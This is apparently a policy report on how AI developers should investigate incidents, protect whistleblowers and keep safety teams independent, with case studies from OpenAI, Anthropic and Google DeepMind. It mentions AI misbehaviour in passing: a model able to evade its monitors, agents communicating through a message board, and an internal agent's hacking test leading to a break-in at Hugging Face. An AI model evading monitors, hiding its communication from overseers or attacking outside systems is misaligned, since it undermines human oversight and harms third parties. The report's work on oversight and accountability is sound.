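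Goodfire's position is different because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Thezvi compares it to contract work and relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. A contractor can find serious problems and be frank about them, but a regulator should count Goodfire's work as help for OpenAI and look elsewhere for a check on the company, which needs both.

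As thezvi points out, none of the four projects examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An assessor might find that a model is deceptive without learning that a manager had known and released it anyway. ITPro reports that OpenAI presents the assessments as supporting its promise, under the White House Accord, to accept independent assessment of its safety controls. The assessments may well satisfy that promise, but staff may not use a control that works. In June, whether staff used the controls turned out to matter more than whether the controls worked.

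Several former OpenAI researchers consider the November terms a retreat. Tomek Korbak, who was the company's technical contact for METR and Redwood before it dismissed him, called Altman's September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to walk back. Mikita Balesni says that in his last week at the company he watched outside assessors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the pledge had not made these negotiations unnecessary, and nobody had a good answer.

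OpenAI replied to the criticism that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. It expects to deepen the relationships and share what it learns. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, says the assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

OpenAI is right that the industry has not agreed on a standard, and short pilots are a reasonable way to find security problems before giving outsiders more access. Its reply is less convincing as an explanation for the gap between the pledge and the agreements, because Altman did not need an industry standard to know roughly what an OpenAI employee can see, and some written benchmarks already exist. METR's October proposal is one, and Transluce will document its conditions using another, the AI Evaluator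 Forum's AEF-1 standard. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had already argued a year earlier that outside assessments protect against blind spots, which is the same reason Von Arx gives for letting assessors interview employees freely.

OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. OpenAI has said that this assessment will include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. If assessors can also read internal messages and hold unscheduled interviews, the autumn terms will look like a cautious start, but Korbak's description will be hard to dispute if the limits stay the same.

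### Agreeing terms before the next incident

A developer has a strong negotiating position after an incident, because investigators want to begin at once and only the developer holds the evidence. It should therefore sign a standing agreement with two or more investigating organisations beforehand. The non-executive members of the board safety committee should choose these organisations, so that executives cannot pick the friendliest one after an incident.

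The investigators should set the questions and the dates. The company may add questions, as OpenAI did, but not remove any. The unit should answer each request for access within two working days, and any refusal should go automatically to the committee. The agreement should list the permitted grounds for redaction, such as a live security weakness, personal data or a specific trade secret. "Non-public information" is too broad, since nearly everything an internal investigation finds is non-public. If the company has not asked for a redaction within ten working days, the investigators should be free to publish. The committee and the regulator should always receive both the first draft and the unredacted text.

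The hardest problem, which METR admitted to, is that investigators want to be invited back. A contract can reduce this problem if it lasts three years, covers every serious incident in that time, and doesn't let the developer end it because of a finding. The investigators would then know that they could not lose the next case by writing a harsh report, although they might still lose the next contract. Staggering the contracts would help, so that the committee never replaces all the investigators at once.

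Executives will worry about giving such wide access to an organisation that also works for their competitors, as METR does. OpenAI's protocols already cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and a developer could bar investigators from similar work at a rival for some months. A long ban would be a mistake because so few people can do this work that there would soon be nobody left to investigate. A public body that employed its own investigators would not need to win its next contract, and its power to compel evidence would not expire after three years.

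## Running a protected reporting channel

Some facts about an incident are never recorded, such as an objection someone made in a meeting or the reason a test continued after an alert. Employees know these facts, but those who report them may lose their jobs, valuable shares and their standing in a small industry. A protected disclosure is a report that the law forbids an employer to punish someone for making. The unit has to know which reports qualify, because an employee who wrongly expects protection may take a risk they would otherwise avoid.

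### What the law protects

SB 53's whistleblower rules took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. They mainly protect "covered employees", whom the California Legislature defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's safety rules. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but not proof.

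The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that this definition could be read broadly, to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly, to include only the few safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. Employees in California whom it doesn't cover can still use the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. SB 53 made that law more useful by turning safety promises into legal duties, so any employee can now report that a large developer has broken its published safety framework or made a misleading statement about it.

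Large developers must also provide an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The developer must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must show the reports and its responses to its officers and directors, but it need not show a report to an officer or director accused in it.

An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but protection against retaliation requires reasonable cause, which is a higher standard. LawAI points out that someone could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them. SB 53 does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify the reporter, and it does not bar the company's own lawyers from running the channel.

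An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. They must show that their report probably contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision anyway. A judge can intervene before trial and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. The company may also have to pay a successful employee's legal fees. The state's fine for retaliation is much weaker, at no more than $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue receives in less than 11 minutes.

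Article 87 of the EU AI Act extends the EU Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. According to Kodama and Chen, these protections become enforceable in August 2026. The directive covers employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer for someone else's report. A person may report internally or go straight to a public authority. People who go to the press are protected only in limited circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger or an earlier report was not acted on. An employer accused of retaliation must justify its decision, and national law provides compensation and temporary relief.

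Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice also promised not to retaliate against "any person" who gives the authorities information about systemic risks acquired through work for the company. They must remind their workers of the whistleblower policy every year. The European AI Office accepts reports through an online tool.

The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI workers. In May 2025 Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) lists what these workers could report: security weaknesses, violations of federal law, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. The pending bill would forbid employers to dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist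 or harass them for such reports.

The bill was still pending on November 5, 2026. In late September Grassley had tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. He and Chris Coons, a Democrat, had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, called the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. On December 1 Lau and colleagues wrote that lawmakers were still pushing to add chip export rules to the defence bill, and it was unclear whether the whistleblower amendment would survive. If Congress passes neither text before its term ends in January, supporters will have to reintroduce the proposal.

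| | California | European Union | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees, with extra protection for those who manage incident risks | Employees, contractors, applicants and former staff | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| What they may report | Violations of law; covered employees may also report catastrophic dangers | Breaches of the AI Act | Security weaknesses, legal violations, and failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
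| To whom | A superior, a colleague who can investigate, or the authorities | The company's channel or a public authority; the public in limited cases | The company, regulators, the Justice Department or Congress |
| Main remedy | A lawsuit, early court orders and legal fees | Compensation and temporary relief under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

### A contractor, a lawful danger and an outside assessor

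Suppose a developer hires a contractor to attack its model and look for weaknesses. The contractor discovers that the model can evade its monitors, reports this to the attorney general, and does not get another contract. California's whistleblower laws probably do not protect the contractor, although LawAI suggests that someone who worked full-time for one company for a long period might persuade a court that they were really an employee. European law and the federal bill would protect the contractor. Until California changes its law, a developer can promise in its contracts that the unit will review any decision to drop a contractor within a year of their report.

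A researcher who objects to a lawful practice may have no legal protection for reporting it. For example, no law forbids a company from planning a model that does most of its reasoning in a form nobody can read. To be protected in California for reporting such a plan, the researcher would need to be a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the plan posed a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The law's definition excludes a danger that might kill 49 people and any cyberattack that a person directs, however large.

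The researcher should therefore check what the company has promised. If its published framework commits it to monitoring the model's reasoning, the plan may violate that framework, and any employee can report a violation. The federal bill would make this check unnecessary because it protects reports of a "substantial and specific" danger. According to Sayidali and colleagues, this standard has protected federal employees for decades, and courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic. A company might object that the standard is broad enough to protect ordinary disagreements about research. The words "substantial" and "specific" exclude many of these, but judges would have to decide the difficult cases.

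The law is weakest for an employee who confides in an outside evaluator. An engineer might tell a visiting evaluator that a manager overruled a safety objection, but the evaluator is not one of SB 53's permitted recipients, and PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Bill Overview* does not list evaluators among the federal bill's recipients. LawAI adds that SB 53 does not protect evaluators from retaliation. The EU directive partly solves this problem by letting a company appoint an outside body to run its internal channel, so a developer could give an evaluator that role.

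In California, the engineer should make the same report to the unit or the attorney general before speaking to the assessor. This would create a dated record of a report that the law may protect, although it would not protect the conversation with the assessor. The developer should also promise in its agreement with the assessor not to punish staff for answering questions truthfully.

### How NASA gets pilots to report their mistakes

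A reporting system in aviation has worked on a large scale for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

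The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA has expertise in aviation but does not regulate pilots. The FAA still pays for the programme, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA a report with their name and contact details. Two analysts screen it within three working days and may call the reporter with questions. NASA then removes identifying details and returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, date-stamped as a receipt. The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes.

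Pilots also have a personal reason to report. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it will normally waive the penalty as long as the pilot reported the violation within ten days, it was unintentional, and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million since it began. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. These figures are good evidence that people will report their own mistakes to a body that cannot punish them. They do not show how many accidents the reports prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the same period.

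An AI version would have to protect reporters' identities even though few people work on any one system. If an account of a failed test fits four employees at one developer, a reader has a one-in-four chance of guessing who wrote it, even with the names removed. If five similar developers sent their reports to the same outside body, and that body withheld the company's name, the account might fit 20 people. A shared system would also carry warnings from one company to another, which United's internal notice could not do.

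NASA's system is designed for honest mistakes and does not settle accusations against a chief executive, so a developer would still need its own channel. But the developer could adopt the FAA's waiver and promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake reported within ten days. The on-call staff who let OpenAI's hacking test continue on June 27 would then have had until July 7, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face began, to report second thoughts.

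### From report to follow-up

The developer's own channel should send reports to the unit, not to the reporter's manager, the personnel department or the company's lawyers. People should be able to report by telephone, in person or through a website hosted outside the company's network. Contractors and visiting assessors need the same access as employees.

An anonymous reporter should receive a random case number and a password for a private mailbox, where the unit can ask questions without learning the person's name. This is essential because a first report is often too vague to investigate. For example, "The agents are talking to each other" could describe a normal feature or a serious breach, and the unit may need to ask which test the reporter means.

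The website should warn people to use their own devices and to avoid attaching files that contain their names. Even then, the company may work out who wrote a report from its style or because few people knew the facts. The unit can make this harder by rewriting the report before showing it to anyone and by using its standing access to records instead of asking for files.

The unit then sorts reports by urgency. The deadlines are judgements based on how quickly evidence can disappear.

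| Type of report | Deadline | First action |
|---|---|---|
| A danger is continuing, or someone may delete evidence | One hour | The on-call officer orders a hold and, if necessary, stops the test |
| A reportable incident or retaliation may have occurred | One working day | The unit assigns an investigator and records when the company learned of it |
| The concern is serious but not urgent | Seven days | The unit decides whether to open a case |
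| The complaint belongs elsewhere | 14 days | The unit passes it on if the reporter agrees |

The late-May sighting of the message board at OpenAI would have belonged in the first row, even if the team that saw it thought it was probably harmless. The on-call officer could have copied the board that day and asked who else had seen agents using it. Preserving the evidence would have taken no more than an hour, although understanding the behaviour would have taken longer.

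The form should first ask whether the report accuses an executive, a director or a member of the unit. A report about an executive should go to the non-executive directors on the board safety committee, and one about the unit's head should go to internal audit. If the report accuses a director, the other non-executives should appoint an outside investigator and inform the regulator. SB 53 lets a company keep an accused officer from seeing the report, but that may not help if the officer's deputy receives it.

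Feedback should follow a fixed schedule. The EU directive requires companies to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. California's monthly updates suit AI incidents better because systems and staff change quickly. The unit can tell the reporter that an investigation is continuing without revealing evidence about other people. When it closes a case, it should tell the reporter what it found and what will change, or why nothing will. A reporter who disagrees should be able to ask the committee to review the case.

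Retaliation can begin long after a report is made. The unit should therefore compare the reporter's pay, performance ratings, projects and access to meetings with those of similar colleagues after 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. It should also review any proposal to dismiss the reporter before it takes effect. The unit cannot do this for anonymous reporters, so it should offer them the option of giving their name in confidence to one officer.

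The committee should also look at reporters as a group. Suppose 10% of comparable staff leave each year, but six of the 20 people who made reports left within a year. If reporters were no more likely to leave than anyone else, the chance of six or more departures would be about 1%. That would give the committee a good reason to interview those who left, though it would not prove retaliation, since people who are already unhappy may be more likely both to report and to leave.

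### What the companies have promised

Much of the current concern about AI companies' contracts comes from a dispute at OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who was leaving the company, refused to sign an agreement never to criticise it. According to Sayidali and colleagues, this put at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage and released most former employees from similar promises. Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares, but employees who read the agreement could not have known that it would never take back theirs.

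In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not cover risks that were still legal. They asked companies to create an anonymous way to report concerns to directors, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, made the same complaint about restrictive agreements and reported that 22 groups had written in support of his bill.

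OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy later that year. It offers staff several internal contacts and an anonymous telephone line, forbids retaliation, and recognises their right to go to government agencies. Anthropic put its promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it manages dangerous capabilities. The October 2024 version let staff report violations of the policy anonymously and promised a route to the board if a report concerned the officer in charge. Anthropic also promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop people raising safety concerns or revealing that such a clause existed. Google's code of conduct forbids retaliation and offers a helpline, but the code covers misconduct in general.

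OpenAI's policy covers a wider range of complaints than Anthropic's 2024 commitments, but Anthropic's are more precise about safety and about accusations against the person in charge. Someone deciding whether to use either channel would also want to know how many people had used it, how long the company took to answer them, and what happened to their careers. A written ban on retaliation doesn't provide that information, and the dismissals at OpenAI in autumn 2026 made the need for it more urgent.

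### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for METR, along with Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni was working on an agreement among AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable, and Wang had helped lead work on the safety case for OpenAI's models.

The dispute began on September 1, when The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", and the company opened an investigation into the leak. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on the app Signal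 to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on METR's investigation. About a week later, the company called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

OpenAI says its investigation found violations of "clear policies for handling sensitive information", and that it did not dismiss anyone for raising safety concerns or speaking out. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping their model designs secret, because a rival could copy them. Disappearing messages also make it impossible to check later what someone shared.

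Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute OpenAI's account. In their letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking the Astra story and say they don't know who did. They point out that the story hurt their own effort to agree on limits for unreadable models. Korbak says that the investigation with METR had no precedent, that OpenAI was still writing its rules during the work, and that he tried to follow them. He considers disappearing messages a basic security practice.

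Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. He also discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by advocates for AI whistleblowers, quotes Balesni as saying that he lost OpenAI's trust for "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Greenblatt told the Journal that he never gives confidential information to reporters.

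Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting and, she says, failed to remove it when she asked nearly a year earlier. She opened one sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong.

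Several facts would help settle the dispute, but neither side has established them:

- who gave The Information its story;
- whether any of the three researchers shared confidential information with Greenblatt;
- which written rules applied to their conversations, and when OpenAI adopted them;
- whether the company treated other staff who used Signal in the same way;
- whether the researchers' safety concerns influenced the decision.

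OpenAI could answer the question about the rules by publishing the policy it relied on, with its date and any later changes. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what information they were accused of mishandling. The company may need to keep that information confidential, but it could have explained the charge to each of them privately. The deleted messages are a problem for both sides because they might have cleared the researchers.

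SB 53 would probably not protect the conversations with Greenblatt, since he is not one of its permitted recipients. It might protect the researchers' internal warnings. Balesni had raised the danger of unreadable models, and Korbak had complained that METR would not get enough access. To win in court, they would have to be covered employees who had reasonable cause to believe that their warnings revealed a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. If they could also show that the warnings contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

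Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. That is a second-hand account from someone with an interest in the dispute, and no published survey shows how common the fear is. But even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, staff may become afraid because they cannot judge those reasons and may not know which conversations could get them fired. Korbak and colleagues asked the company to publish clear rules for working with outside safety organisations.

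In an earlier, similar case, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee and said her departure was unrelated to her objections. She denies the accusation. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but also with a complaint against her that happened to come soon after the launch dispute. An independent reviewer would need to read that complaint, find out when the company received it, and compare her dismissal with the punishments in similar cases.

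### Protecting secrets and reporters together

A developer can protect its designs without forbidding staff to discuss its conduct. Someone who wants to report that managers ignored a warning seldom needs to reveal how a model works. If the design is part of the problem, the employee can name the relevant document and let an authorised investigator read it in a secure room.

SB 53 already provides for public officials to receive sensitive reports. California exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law, and officials must consider trade secrets and security before they pass a report to another agency. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic told staff to share information except in named categories, including model architecture. Such a rule may exclude something important, but employees at least know what they may not share.

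The rules for outside contact should name the approved organisations and the kinds of information staff may share. The company should also provide a messaging service that outsiders can use. Staff should be able to get an answer about a doubtful case within one working day, and the unit should keep a copy of it. If the company later changes a rule, it should not punish anyone for following the old one.

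Leak investigations need their own limits because security staff who search an employee's phone could find a protected message to a regulator or another employee's anonymous report. The company should ask an outside reviewer to examine the phone and hand over only messages relevant to the suspected leak. If the person under investigation has made a safety report in the previous two years, the search and any punishment should require the board safety committee's approval. The company could still dismiss an employee who sold its secrets, but people the employee had complained about would be less likely to make that decision.

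Contracts should state that no confidentiality or non-disparagement clause prevents a report to the authorities. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, wants the federal bill to bar companies from impeding such reports, as a rule for securities whistleblowers already does. It also wants the bill to protect public disclosures when other channels have failed or a serious danger is imminent. The second proposal is riskier because a public disclosure cannot be undone. Limiting the protection to facts people need to avoid the danger would reduce that risk.

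### Whether staff trust the channel

A year without safety reports can be a bad sign if staff don't trust the channel, because a company with many problems can then be more likely to receive no reports than a company with few.

Suppose Company A has one serious problem in a year, and the employee who sees it has an 80% chance of reporting it, so the chance of no reports is 20%. Company B has 20 serious problems, each seen by a different employee who has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be A or B, and then learns only that it received no reports, they should think it is more likely to be B.

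A rise in reports is also ambiguous, because it may mean that conditions have worsened or that staff have begun to trust the channel. NASA warns against using its own report totals to estimate how often problems occur in flight, because reporting is voluntary.

Checking what staff knew before each incident gives better evidence. If investigators find that employees had noticed the problem in eight of ten incidents but reported it in only two, the channel could have helped in six more. OpenAI could ask this about the warnings before July. Investigators would have to promise not to punish people for staying silent, or nobody would admit to noticing anything.

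An outside organisation should also survey staff anonymously every year. It should ask whether they would report a concern about their own manager, not just whether they know how. Nearly everyone in Boeing's survey knew how to report pressure, but many still felt pressured. The annual survey should include former staff, since those who trusted the company least may no longer work there.

The unit can then compare several signs of whether staff trust the channel. Trust is probably growing if more reporters give their names and if people who have used the channel say they would use it again. It is probably falling if staff increasingly take concerns to regulators or journalists without telling the unit first. No single sign is conclusive, because an external report may be the right choice in an emergency, and an employee who trusts the channel may still prefer to be anonymous.

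The unit should publish the number of reports it received, how quickly it answered them and how many led to a change. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. If a developer's own channel received no reports in a year when its staff went to the attorney general, its directors should ask why. In a small company, even these totals could identify someone, so the unit may have to combine figures from several years or give some only to the committee.

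## Checking how independent today's safety teams are

A report to a safety team achieves little if the executives it concerns can overrule, defund or dissolve that team. None of the company documents discussed below sets up an evidence unit, so the seven tests of independence can only be applied to the closest equivalents, such as safety committees and policy officers. The findings on OpenAI run to November 2026, but those on the other companies come mostly from older documents, and newer policies may have made some of them outdated.

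### OpenAI's three safety bodies

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, OpenAI Group PBC. The committee began in 2024 as an advisory group that included Sam Altman, the chief executive. He left it that September, when the committee gained the authority to delay releases, according to Fortune (2024).

OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) names the members at that point:

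- Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who chairs the committee
- Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora
- Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general
- Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer

The committee still had four members in November 2025, when Kolter told the Associated Press that its work covered the "entire swath" of safety and security issues, including chatbots that harm people's mental health (Fortune (2025)). On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, to the committee, which now has five members if nobody has left.

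D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman also sit on the company's board, so most of the committee has duties to the business it oversees. Quora is a major OpenAI customer through its Poe service. Christiano advises the US government's AI testing centre but will stay out of its work on OpenAI and all its model evaluations. The announcement of his appointment leaves out whether he holds OpenAI shares from his time at the company, which matters for the test on pay.

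The second body, the Safety Advisory Group, works inside the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, the group reviews how dangerous a model could be and whether its safeguards are good enough. The chief executive or a designee appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The framework does not name the members or the chair.

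The group can only make recommendations. OpenAI's leadership makes every final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk, and may decide without the group's participation. The framework says the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'" and asks it to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. That is sensible advice for choosing between two equally good safeguards, but a member hoping for reappointment may read it as a warning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, still treats the group's review as optional, since safety determinations "may be reviewed" with it.

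Almost nothing is public about the third body, the Mission Advisory Council, and its members and powers have not been disclosed. Korbak and colleagues addressed their October letter to all three bodies and described them as responsible for overseeing safety.

The order of authority is therefore fairly clear at the lower levels but unclear at the top. The chief executive can overrule the Safety Advisory Group. The Safety and Security Committee can review the chief executive's decision and stop a release, and the board can reverse it. But a board can normally change or dissolve its own committees, and OpenAI has not published the resolution that defines this committee's authority. With Christiano's arrival, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board.

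### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

Much of the committee's power comes from a bargain. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, checked these one by one on September 3, 2026. The concessions that bear most directly on independence are these:

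- On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The committee has a contractual right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security, and can require safeguards up to and including a halt to a release.
- Its chair sits only on the Foundation's board and may observe the company's board meetings.
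- The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it needs, free of charge.
- Within a year, a second director must sit only on the Foundation's board.
- The company must publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission.

Christiano appears to satisfy the requirement for a second director, since he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He was appointed six days after the critics pointed out that the seat was empty. They had also found no sign of the first annual report, which was due around the end of October.

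These promises are stronger than a company policy because two public officials negotiated them and meet OpenAI's leaders regularly. California's attorney general can also hire experts at the Foundation's expense. But outsiders cannot check the most important promise, the committee's right of approval, because OpenAI has not published the contract that grants it or explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

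That gap matters because a power to halt releases would not have applied to the internal-only research model behind most of the July attack. Whether the committee could have stopped the hacking tests depends on the unpublished contract. It is also not public whether anyone told the committee about the warnings in May and June.

The committee also appears to lack staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee oversee the company. Without staff, its five part-time directors could hardly read a thousand transcripts. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may be weak evidence about the committee's authority.

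The critics opposed the restructuring from the start, and some of their conclusions aren't fully supported by their evidence. They rate OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule on considering only the mission, largely because the July incident happened, but a company can have a serious accident while obeying that rule. Their finding about missing staff is more useful, because OpenAI could refute it by naming the people.

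### Two frameworks with different force

OpenAI now has two safety frameworks. It uses one of them, the *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53, so what OpenAI put in this document determines which of its promises are enforceable.

Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a watered-down version of the older *Preparedness Framework*, and the comparison holds on several points. In the older document, OpenAI commits to working with outside evaluators when it decides a release warrants deeper testing and such testing is available, whereas in the newer one it "may solicit and obtain input". The older framework covers significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally, while the newer one mostly covers models released outside the company and covers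 internal use only "in some cases". OpenAI says in the newer framework that the document is meant to meet baseline legal requirements and that the company will keep using the older one where its own practices go further. The criticism and OpenAI's reply can both be true, but a manager under pressure is more likely to drop a promise that no official can enforce than one that an official can.

The newer framework refers readers to the appendix of the older one for "additional detail" on who decides what. California could argue that this reference makes the appendix enforceable, and OpenAI could answer that it is not a commitment. Even if the appendix is enforceable, it would not help a safety team much, because it denies the Safety Advisory Group a veto.

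The newer framework also describes a plan for responding to AI safety incidents, with stages for detection, investigation, mitigation and outside reporting, but none for preserving evidence. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the framework, and executives present material changes to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", wording that does not require the committee's approval.

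### One executive for research and safety

The Wall Street Journal identifies Mia Glaese as OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, so one executive is responsible for both the work that creates new models and the work that may show they are unsafe. OpenAI says that during the negotiations over METR's inquiry, Glaese wanted to make sure outside groups could not see the company's intellectual property. That is a proper concern for a head of research, but a separate head of safety might have argued for wider access, and the chief executive would have heard both cases. When one person holds both roles, she may settle on a compromise before anyone else learns that the two concerns conflicted.

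OpenAI's record of dissolving safety teams raises a related doubt. In July 2023 it announced Superalignment, a team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders resigned. In October 2024 it disbanded a group that advised on whether the company and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work.

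OpenAI set up the third team, mission alignment, in September 2024 and had disbanded it by February 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven members moved to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist".

Reorganisation does not prove that the work stopped. The mission alignment team's job was to promote the company's purpose, which is quite different from testing models, and its members may do as much good elsewhere. But management could close any of the three teams at will, because none had a fixed term, a protected budget or a director who had to consent to its closure. The head of safety systems also announced his departure in July 2026, days before the attack on Hugging Face, so that post was changing hands when the company's worst incident began.

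### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Anthropic gives its main safety role to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took the post in October 2024. Under the policy then in force, the officer approved decisions on training and release, received reports of violations, and had to tell the board promptly about any that posed a material risk of catastrophe. He and the chief executive jointly decided whether safeguards were adequate, and had to share that decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

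That gave the officer more formal authority than OpenAI's advisory group has. But Anthropic gave Kaplan both research and safety roles, and as a co-founder he holds a large stake in the company. The policy left open what would happen if he and the chief executive disagreed.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who own no Anthropic shares and can elect a majority of the board. They influence the company through the directors they choose, who can replace the chief executive. The trustees do not run safety reviews. Their control is real but slow, so it is better suited to changing the company's direction than to stopping a test at short notice. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

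Version 3 of the scaling policy took effect on February 24, 2026. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The new version dropped that commitment for cases where Anthropic lacks a significant lead over competitors, and added published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

Anthropic's reasoning is that a careful developer that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. That may be right about the industry, but the new policy weakens the officer's position inside the company. Under the old policy, an officer who found the safeguards inadequate could point to a rule that required a pause. Now the officer may also have to win an argument about competitors, a subject the chief executive will usually claim to know more about. The risk reports partly make up for this, because a weak justification is harder to defend once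 outsiders can read it.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

Senior staff lead Google DeepMind's safety bodies. In April 2025, co-founder Shane Legg led its AGI Safety Council, while its chief operating officer and its vice president for responsibility co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Under the company's Frontier Safety Framework, internal governance bodies of this kind review the response when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, but the published framework does not give them a veto.

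Google's management and the board of its parent, Alphabet, sit above the councils. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended without one in 2021. An engineer who takes a concern beyond the councils would therefore reach executives who are also responsible for Google's search and advertising businesses. Alphabet's size may help, though, because a delay to one model threatens Alphabet less than it would threaten a company that sells little else.

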